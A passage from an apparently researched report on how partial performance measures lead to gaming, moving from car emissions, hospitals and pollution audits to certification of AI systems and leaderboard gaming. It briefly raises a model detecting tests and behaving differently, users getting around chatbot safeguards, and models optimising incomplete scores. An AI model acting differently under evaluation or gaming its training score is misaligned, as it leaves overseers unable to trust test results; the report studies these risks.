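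Another possibility is that people drive less carefully when their car uses less fuel. Reynaert and Sallee reject this as a major cause because they would expect the gap to grow faster for diesel cars, which are more efficient, and report no such pattern. But the estimates in their appendix show the gap rising by 49 points for diesel cars by 2014 and by 32 for petrol cars. Careless driving could therefore explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, since drivers of petrol cars would have had to waste nearly a third more fuel than before.

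Car buyers may have gained from the gaming. It saved carmakers money, and in Reynaert and Sallee's simulations the resulting price cuts were worth more to buyers than the accurate information they lost. But the missing emissions reductions meant lost climate benefits worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014.

Volkswagen cheated on tests for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The two Volkswagens among them emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit, although both models had passed the laboratory test. The company admitted in 2015 that it had installed software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

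The road test exposed the cheating because it did not follow the pattern the software was designed to recognise. Reynaert has called for more realistic and more random official tests, enforced by third parties, according to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases.

### Surprise inspections of American hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning, but staff know when the inspectors have arrived. AcademyHealth, an association for health researchers, says the visits take place every 18 to 36 months and last about a week. Losing accreditation can damage a hospital's reputation or lead to its closure, so many hospitals train their staff in "survey readiness".

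*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 who were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It compared about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after.

| | Died within 30 days, other weeks | Died within 30 days, inspection weeks | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
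|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.21% | 7.03% | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 6.41% | 5.93% | −0.38 (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The overall difference is about one death per 830 admissions. In relative terms, deaths fell by 1.5% across all hospitals and 5.9% in major teaching hospitals, according to The Rheumatologist, a magazine for doctors. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. But when Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the actual overall fall in deaths was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled results.

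Hospitals do not seem to have achieved this by choosing easier patients. The number of admissions, the patients' characteristics and the procedures they received were similar in both periods. The comparison may understate the effect, because some patients admitted just before a visit were still in hospital when the inspectors came and may have benefited too.

Inspectors look at things like infection control and patient safety, but the study found no significant change in its measures of these, including rates of a common hospital infection. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses became more vigilant about everything. If so, being watched improved care that the inspectors were not directly checking, as the two-task model predicts when tasks are complements. Alternatively, infections and other safety problems may have been too rare for a small improvement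 to show up.

Major teaching hospitals admitted about 900,000 Medicare patients a year. If they could keep the death rate among these patients 0.38 percentage points lower all year, about 3,400 fewer would die. This estimate is optimistic because staff may be able to stay more vigilant for a week but not for a year.

### Auditors paid by the factories they audit

An unpredictable inspection is of little use if the inspector has a reason to lie. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, highly polluting factories have had to submit an independent audit every year since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many violations may lose customers. The factories in one study paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking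 all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old arrangement. The rest, chosen by lottery, had audits with four new features:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
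- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

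The repeat readings showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. The table also shows a strong threshold effect.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

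Across all the air and water pollutants studied, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

So many audit readings fell just under the limit that invented figures are a more likely explanation than factories controlling their pollution that precisely, especially when audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include. Some mismatches may still have come from accurate readings. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could have run its pollution controls properly on the day and switched them off before the engineers arrived.

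About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of this came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, though the difference was only marginally significant. Air pollution was 0.05 lower, which could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also strongly influenced the result. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduced the overall estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

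The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, but many of them still broke the rules. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave a factory slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

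The trial could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment at a higher fee, repeat readings and accuracy bonuses, because every factory in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of these would work alone. For example, auditors might accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and factories could still shop for a lenient auditor if they were free to choose.

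The bonuses began only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence of their effect. The pollution that auditors reported had been falling at factories in the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories when the bonuses started. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest. However, the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year and showed them how the formula would have scored their earlier readings, and either could have contributed to the jump.

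Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but their calculation excludes some of what factories spent on reducing pollution. 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, reported that the regulator was changing its rules to make audits independent.

Two years may be too short to show whether auditors would stay honest, because factories could eventually find ways to influence the auditors assigned to them or the engineers who check the auditors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes a similar problem in China, where cities did not choose the companies that ran their air-quality monitors. Some cities gave other contracts to the company assigned to them, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed. A city may therefore be able to win over a monitoring company it did not choose.

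## How large the effects are and what they depend on

Few of the studies described so far report anything like a transfer ratio. The table below gives one wherever both changes are in comparable units. It counts any improvement as positive, including a fall in deaths or defects. The first group of rows compares the measured output with a different one, such as maths with science. The second group compares it with an independent check of the same output, such as a state test with the national test. A question mark marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

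The table also includes Advancing Quality, a scheme that from October 2008 rewarded hospitals in north-west England for good care of patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and of patients having certain planned operations. The figures come from earlier evaluations, which Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*.

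| Study | Measured output | Unmeasured output or check | Transfer ratio | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFFERENT OUTPUTS | | | | |
| Factory bonus, China | Output +16% | Defects +33% | −2 | Strong: randomised |
| Piece rate for packing envelopes, US | Output −7% (?) | Looking-up mistakes −59% | None, but quality improved | Strong: randomised, though only 66 workers |
| Payments to family doctors, UK | Paid tests +3.9 points against trend | Unpaid tests −5.6 points against trend | −1.4, or 0.7 if measured from 2002–03 | Weak: no control group |
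| Nursing-home ratings, US (Lu) | Improved | Worsened | Negative, size unknown | Moderate: published against unpublished measures |
| Nursing-home ratings, US (short stays) | Varied between homes | Generally improved | Unknown | Moderate: same approach |
| Pay per passenger, Chile | Passengers carried, change unknown | Accidents +67%, waits −13% | Unknown | Moderate: similar routes |
| Promotion tests, Chicago | Maths and reading +0.20 SD | Science and social studies +0.06 SD | 0.3 | Weak: no control group |
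| Teacher bonuses, India | Maths and language +0.22 SD | Science and social studies +0.15 SD | 0.7 | Strong: randomised |
| Texas schools avoiding the bottom rating | Maths passes +4.7 points | Four-year college +1.9 points | 0.4 | Moderate: year groups in the same school |
| Texas schools seeking the higher rating | Maths passes −0.4 points (?) | Four-year college −1.8 points | None, but attendance fell | Moderate: same approach |
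| Dutch job contracts, unemployed clients | Jobs +2.8 points | Jobs over a year +0.5 points (?) | 0.2 | Moderate: other client types |
| Dutch job contracts, disabled clients | Jobs +1.2 points (?) | Jobs over a year −2.1 points | None, but long jobs fell | Moderate: same approach |
| Advancing Quality, England | Deaths −0.88 points, rewarded conditions | Deaths +0.39 points, six other conditions (?) | −0.4 | Moderate: rest of England |
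| Waiting-list targets, England | Longest waits −55 days | Deaths −0.33 points | Units differ, no harm found | Moderate: Scotland |
| Four-hour target, England | Stays −21 minutes | Deaths −14% | Units differ, health improved | Moderate: spike at four hours |
| Surgeons' death rates, US | Deaths after bypass −1 point | Heart-failure readmissions of sicker patients +2.3 points | Units differ, health worsened | Moderate: other states |
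| SAME OUTPUT, INDEPENDENT CHECK | | | | |
| State test, Kentucky | Reading +0.75 SD | National test, no rise | 0 (about 0.25 in maths) | Weak: one state |
| State test, Texas | Reading +0.31 to +0.49 SD | National test +0.13 to +0.15 SD | 0.3 to 0.4 | Weak: ignores the national trend |
| Promotion tests, Chicago | Iowa test +0.20 to +0.30 SD | State test −0.18 to +0.02 SD | About 0 | Moderate: other districts |
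| Teacher prizes, Kenya | Rose | Exams without prizes, no rise | 0 | Strong: randomised |
| Four-hour target, England | Official figure +19 points | Patient survey +8 points | 0.4 | Weak: dates do not match |
| Waits for admission, England | Official wait fell sharply | Total wait did not fall | 0 | Weak: before and after |
| Fuel use of cars, Europe | Laboratory figures improved | About a third of the gain appeared on the road | 0.35 | Moderate: no unaffected carmakers |
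| Air monitoring, US | Pollution on monitored days −2.3% | Pollution on other days −0.6% (?) | 0.3 | Moderate: closure of monitoring sites |

SD = standard deviations.

Of the 16 results for a different output, six show the unmeasured work getting worse and eight show it getting better. The bus drivers' results go both ways, and the family doctors' depend on the comparison. Only seven of the 16 have a ratio. Two of the ratios are negative, four are between zero and one, and the doctors' could be either. The three randomised studies are split, with harm in China and improvements in India and among the envelope packers. These counts are a rough guide at best. For example, something other than the waiting-list targets probably caused the fall in deaths in England.

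The independent checks are more consistent. Every ratio is between zero and about 0.4, so most of the reported improvement did not show up in the check. Some gains are real, though, as Texas's maths results suggest. Jacob's *The Changing Federal Role in School Accountability* concludes from several studies that school accountability raised younger pupils' maths scores on the national test. In the abstract of the published version of his Chicago study, Jacob reports the lack of improvement on the state test only for younger pupils.

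Chicago's two ratios look odd together, because the policy apparently raised science scores more than it raised maths scores on a different test. One possible reason is that the science test was also an Iowa test. Pupils who had learned to concentrate to the end of one Iowa test, or had got used to its format, might do better on the others.

Reviews of performance pay in health care are also mixed. *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care* (Wagenschieber and Blunck, 2024) covers earlier systematic reviews, some of which found that providers neglected unrewarded care or avoided risky patients, while others found no change in which patients providers chose. The Australian Department of Health's *Review of General Practice Incentives* (2024) drew on 30 systematic reviews and found that improvements were mostly in the rewarded activities. This suggests a typical ratio near zero for other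 care, though such reviews often share the same underlying studies.

### Competition for the same time

In the two-task model, the ratio depends on how much harder or easier one task makes the other. Advancing Quality is particularly informative because it seems to have had both effects in the same hospitals.

Britteon and colleagues studied 3.7 million emergency patients with 50 conditions that the scheme did not reward. Overall, their death rate rose slightly relative to the rest of England, but this could have been chance. The effect depended on how much contact the patient's doctor had with the scheme. Among patients whose doctors had no contact with it, either directly or through colleagues, the 30-day death rate rose by 0.32 percentage points. But for each patient with a rewarded condition that a doctor treated per quarter, the death rate among that doctor's other patients fell by 0.008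 points. At that rate, treating about 40 such patients a quarter would cancel out the increase.

The likely explanation is that hospitals diverted shared resources to the rewarded patients, while doctors who treated many of those patients learned things that helped their other patients. Doctors who see a lot of pneumonia may differ from their colleagues in other ways, but the study compared them with doctors elsewhere in England who had similar caseloads.

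Rewarded and unrewarded care can also involve the same work. A Taiwanese scheme rewarded better control of diabetic patients' blood sugar and LDL cholesterol. Their triglycerides, another type of blood fat, also improved, although the scheme did not reward this. *Examining the Long-term Spillover Effects of a Pay-for-Performance Program* attributes the improvement to shared procedures. The English eye clinic was at the other extreme because each appointment could go to only one patient.

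Schools can avoid some of the competition by adding time. Jacob cites a study finding that Florida schools rated "F" lengthened teaching time and introduced compulsory tutoring before and after school. Other American schools took time away from science and social studies, but scores in those subjects do not seem to have fallen. Jacob suggests that better reading and maths may have made up for the lost lessons. He adds that it is hard to say what pupils lost from having less art, music and physical education.

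### Strength and predictability

A stronger reward should change both outputs more, but it need not alter the ratio between the changes. In the worked example with g = 0.5, the agent gives up half a unit of the unmeasured task for each extra unit of the measured one, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.9.

The Chinese factories offer a rough test. Hong and colleagues found that the encouraging letter raised output by 9% over normal without a bonus and by 26% with one. The average defect rate was 0.9% before the letters, 1.2% with the letter alone and 1.6% with the bonus. In both cases, the defect rate rose by roughly 3% for each 1% of extra output. However, the letter alone did not raise defects in the researchers' logarithmic model, so this pattern is only suggestive.

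In the air pollution study, gaming was also greater where pressure was stronger, and the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was largest in counties near the legal limit. But the similar bonuses in Kenya and India suggest that the size of the reward explains little of the difference between studies.

Some rewards may be too weak to have much effect. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, analysed 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers. After correcting for publication bias, they found that money had zero or tiny effects on performance in field experiments. A reward that does not increase the measured work gives people little reason to neglect the rest. But the analysis covers financial rewards, so it is weak evidence about threats of dismissal or closure, like those facing English hospital managers and Chicago schools.

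The predictability of a test matters most for how much of the measured gain also appears on independent checks. Texas teachers knew the format of the state test and European carmakers knew the laboratory routine, and in both cases less than half the gain carried over to the independent check. Ho and colleagues cite a similar example from British general practice, where blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those at other times of year and tended to be at the payment target.

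Neither the Gujarat trial nor any study in the table changed only the predictability of a measure. The best evidence that predictability itself matters is that the gap was smaller around air monitors that ran every third day instead of every sixth.

### Slack and motivation

People can raise a measured output more easily when it has more room for improvement. Among the British doctors' paid activities, Ho and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between how often doctors did an activity before the payments began and how much that rate improved in the first year. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because an activity that already reaches 95% of patients can improve by only five percentage points.

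Room to improve the measured output does not protect the unmeasured one. The Chinese workers on fixed wages had the most room to produce more, and they were the group whose quality fell. Spare time or ability might offer more protection. In an experiment by Fryer and Holden, cited by Hong and colleagues, paying pupils for academic performance had harmful side effects on low achievers but not high achievers. Similarly, unpublished care improved most in nursing homes with good published scores. Researchers did not measure spare capacity directly in either case.

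Staff who care about the unmeasured work will do more of it, but they may still cut back when other work earns a bonus. If the agent in the worked example got twice as much satisfaction from the unmeasured task, they would do more of it, but would still give up half a unit for each extra unit of measured work. They would abandon the unmeasured task completely only at a higher level of measured work.

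Real people may be less willing to make that trade. The Corpus Christi caseworkers kept choosing disadvantaged applicants even though this hurt their centre's figures. Psychologists have long argued that payment could also weaken such commitment. Ho and colleagues suggest this is one reason recorded care fell when British doctors stopped receiving payments, but the doctors may instead have recorded less of the care they gave. Of these factors, motivation has the weakest evidence because the studies rarely measured it.

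### What researchers measure and publish

The table probably makes the overall picture look too favourable because it covers only outputs that someone managed to measure. Managers can often see those outputs too, so workers take a risk by neglecting them.

Employers also fix some problems before researchers study them. According to IZA World of Labor, the American windscreen company made fitters correct their faulty work only after quality had fallen under the piece rate. A study that began after this rule could find no harm, but that would be little evidence of what the piece rate would do without the rule.

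Publication bias could make side effects look more common or larger than they are. In *Framework for identification and measurement of spillover effects in policy implementation*, Francetic, Meacock and colleagues (2022) reviewed 122 papers on health policies, 98 of which reported a statistically significant side effect. They concluded that researchers tend to discuss side effects only when the effects are significant or might explain a surprising result. Side effects include benefits as well as harms, so the bias does not necessarily make rewards look worse.

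The bias that Cala and colleagues found affects the ratio's denominator, the gain in measured output. If published studies exaggerate that gain, the calculated ratio will be too close to zero, as it is when people falsify part of the gain.

Neal and Schanzenbach's well-known finding that Chicago schools favoured pupils near the pass mark can also give the wrong impression of the whole field. Jacob cites three studies with this result, including theirs, and seven that found no clear evidence of it. He adds that studies using low-stakes tests usually do not find it, which suggests that the extra attention went into coaching for the official test.

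The ratios can change a lot with the method. For Advancing Quality, constructing the comparison group differently changed the ratio from about −0.4 to −2. With that method, deaths fell by 0.45 points among patients whose care was rewarded, which could have been chance, and rose by 0.90 points among the others.

Effects expressed in standard deviations still can't be compared directly across fields, because the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the people or organisations in a study vary. If pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and school averages have one of 5, a three-point rise is 0.2 standard deviations for pupils but 0.6 for schools. Neither unit has a natural equivalent in factory pollution. Averaging a ratio for packing defects with one for hospital deaths would therefore not give a useful figure.

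## Which parts of AI systems certificates cover

None of the studies in the table involves AI, but anyone who certifies an AI system also measures only part of what matters. A partial certificate covers only some of a system's properties or components, and how a company might respond to it depends first on which ones.

### What a certificate can vouch for

The most demanding kind of certificate is a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building one from three parts. The safety specification is a formal statement of what the AI system must not do. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

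Suppose the specification for a warehouse robot is that it must never move faster than one metre per second within two metres of a person. The world model assumes the robot's cameras detect anyone in that range within a tenth of a second. If the verifier finds a proof, the robot will obey the rule as long as the assumption holds, but it could still hit someone who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. The proof also doesn't cover harms the specification omits, such as dropping a heavy box on someone's foot.

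Dalrymple and colleagues try to close the first gap by requiring the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification. This is hard to achieve, and a good record of prediction is not enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that errors in what a system observes or remembers can also lead to unsafe decisions. A developer may therefore prove something about only part of a system, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this option. A proof about the robot's brakes would be useful, but would not cover the software that recognises people.

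A management-system certificate covers a company's procedures. The best-known one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. To earn the certificate, a company shows an outside auditor that it has policies for AI, makes particular people responsible for them, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. The standard does not set a maximum error rate for the company's models. A company could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous system because it underestimated a risk.

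Other certificates cover a single property, such as bias. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates or employees. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but it does not have to cover age, disability, or whether the tool picks good employees. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

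The law also doesn't require the tool to pass. An employer that publishes a poor result has met the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The audit can miss problems even in the one property it covers. For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit finds no difference. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, just two women get an interview.

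A fourth kind of certificate reports test results for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic's safety levels put a model on level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or showed a limited ability to act autonomously.

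If a model gives testers working instructions for a weapon, it has that capability. A clean result is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may not have found the right request. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen requests and get no harmful answers, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below one in 1,000. At a million requests a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 harmful answers. The calculation also holds only if users' requests resemble the ones tested.

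A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this hard to rule out by testing alone. The tests cover only the dangers that someone has identified.

### The law in December 2026

Four laws show how much of this regulators require.

| Law | Start date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | For some systems |
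| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No annual audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No annual audit |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | Annual independent audit |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the two later dates for the AI Act, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The listed uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Once the standards appear, a company that follows them will get a "presumption of conformity" with the matching duties (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)). Companies will then have less legal reason to work on hazards that the standards leave out.

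The high-risk duties will not apply to most systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore have a reason to release other systems before the duties take effect and to avoid significant redesigns afterwards, even if those would make the systems safer.

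Providers can also influence whether the rules for AI in products apply to them. Under the amended rules, an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for convenience or better performance do not count. English ambulance trusts had similar discretion in deciding which calls belonged in category A.

The regulation lists four types of system that outside bodies can apply to assess: AI in regulated products, remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Hiring and education systems are not on the list, and their providers assess their own compliance.

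The three American state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, concern developers of the most advanced AI models. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes them as very similar apart from the audits in Illinois. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue transparency reports and tell state officials about serious safety incidents. California and New York do not require an annual outside audit, so officials there depend largely on what the law firm Cooley (2026) calls "self-reported compliance".

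The audits required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

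- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a lot of serious harm. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people in separate frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. The definition also excludes discrimination and invasions of privacy.

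The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks, which, among other things, requires the developer to follow its own framework. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous enough to require action. A developer that promises little will therefore find it easier to pass than one that sets itself strict limits. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the required audit does not directly cover it.

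The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. But the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, while the public gets a redacted report. The EU goes further for some systems built on a company's own general-purpose AI model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the European Commission appoints the assessor, although the company still pays.

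### Leaderboards and hiring audits

The best evidence in this section on how AI companies respond to partial measures comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Anyone can ask a question on its website, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A high score brings publicity, but the votes do not directly measure accuracy or safety.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

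To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

If those margins are 95% confidence intervals, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published only the best score could expect to gain about 20 points by luck. A 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places. The study's simulations, in which versions also differ in quality, suggest larger gains, but the figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 for testing 20.

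Choosing the best of several versions is not always gaming, because users also benefit if that version really is better and the company releases it. Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of other companies' private versions, so they could not establish how much any company inflated its ranking, only that some had an opportunity to do so.

One experiment in the study also resembles teaching to the test. The researchers trained three copies of a small language model for the same length of time but varied how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. Another AI model then compared each copy's answers to Arena questions with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

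| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Increasing the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised the win rate by 26.4 points and lowered the MMLU score by 0.6, a transfer ratio of about zero. MMLU tests different abilities, so the better answers to Arena questions may still have been a real improvement. Because the amount of training was fixed, more Arena data also left less room for other data, just as effort on one task reduces effort on another when the two are substitutes.

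New questions on the Arena sometimes repeat earlier ones, which gives companies with more of its data an advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competed on the site, and their data end in April 2025. The study is good evidence that the rules rewarded selective submission at the time, but the effects may be larger or smaller for the models at the top of the rankings in December 2026.

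A company can also simply skip a required audit. Employers published only 19 audits in the first six months of Local Law 144, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). That number alone does not show that many employers broke the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covered.

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. Staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city department responsible had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 17 violations were not proven, and the 32 companies may not be typical of the city's employers.

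The city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary of the findings on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that hides its use of AI may therefore be less likely to be penalized than one that publishes an incomplete audit. Penalties start at $500, so some employers may not think the audit is worth paying for.

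These findings are evidence of selective reporting and probable non-compliance. Neither the leaderboard study nor the Comptroller's audit measures whether companies move safety staff or money from uncertified hazards to certified ones. Measuring that would require data on a company's spending on each hazard before and after a certificate began to matter, and ideally the same data from similar companies that did not seek one.

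### Models trained against a score

A partial measure can affect how a company divides its staff and money, and it can also affect a model during training. Developers score the model's outputs and adjust the model to score higher. A teacher may keep teaching an untested subject out of professional pride, but nothing comparable in training leads a model to preserve what the score omits.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. People value L features of the world, but the score includes only J of them (J < L). All the features draw on limited resources, and the AI system keeps changing the world to raise the score.

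One of their examples is a video recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of user engagement, the diversity of the videos and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the score counts only revenue and engagement quality, and none of the four can fall below zero. The table uses invented starting values.

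| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best total value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the score helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. After the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each gain. An evaluator who looked only at the score would see steady improvement.

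Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the score will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the score. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes that:

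- the total value and the use of resources both rise continuously with every feature, and the score rises continuously with every feature it includes;
- among the states that are possible and have at least a given total value, no feature can become infinitely large or infinitely small, whatever that given value is;
- at least one omitted feature can fall far enough;
- the score never changes, and the system keeps raising it towards the highest level possible.

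Under these conditions, the total value eventually falls below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough. The second assumption is roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if this assumption fails, a system can maximise at least one incomplete score without permanently driving the total value below every level.

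The loss in the video example is limited because no feature falls below zero. It can be unlimited in a simpler case where only x is in the score, the total value is x + y, and the resource limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Starting from x = y = 0, reducing y to −5 lets x rise to 0.690, and reducing y further to −10 lets x rise to 0.693. A system that maximises x will make the second reduction, even though it gives up five units of y for about 0.003 units of x.

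The theorem is correct, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that every feature uses up resources, so the system can always gain something by letting an omitted feature fall. This rules out cases where neglecting an omitted feature would also lower the score, as when poor reading hurts a pupil's maths results. Field evidence suggests that such links are common in human work, and they may exist in AI systems too.

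Developers also do not train a model forever. In the video example, they would get the best result by stopping at the second row, although they could not identify that row from the score alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the system keeps every omitted feature unchanged while it raises a score that values the included features correctly. People can also avoid the loss by repeatedly changing the score to cover the features that matter most at the time, if the system wastes no resources and does not change the world too quickly.

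A score can reward the wrong behavior even when it omits nothing. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching a goal is worth a large reward, M, but the score also gives M/20 for each moment the system spends at an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the system must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so it gets a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal.

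The Arena experiment did not produce results as extreme as these theorems predict. The copy with the most Arena data lost less than one point on MMLU, leaving it far from the lowest possible score. But it was trained only briefly, and 30% of its training data came from other sources, so the experiment did not test what happens when developers optimise a single score as far as they can.

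## What the evidence implies for partial certification of AI

No one has estimated the transfer ratio for AI developers, but a short calculation shows how low it would have to be for a partial certificate to do harm. Let s be the share of a system's expected harm (likelihood times severity) that the certificate covers, and let m be the proportion by which the developer cuts that covered harm to earn the certificate. The transfer ratio, r, is the proportional cut in the remaining harm divided by m. If covered harm falls by 40% and the rest falls by 10%, r is 0.25. If the rest rises by 20% instead, r is −0.5.

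The covered harm contributes s·m to the total reduction and the rest contributes (1 − s)·r·m. Total harm therefore falls by

m[s + (1 − s)r]

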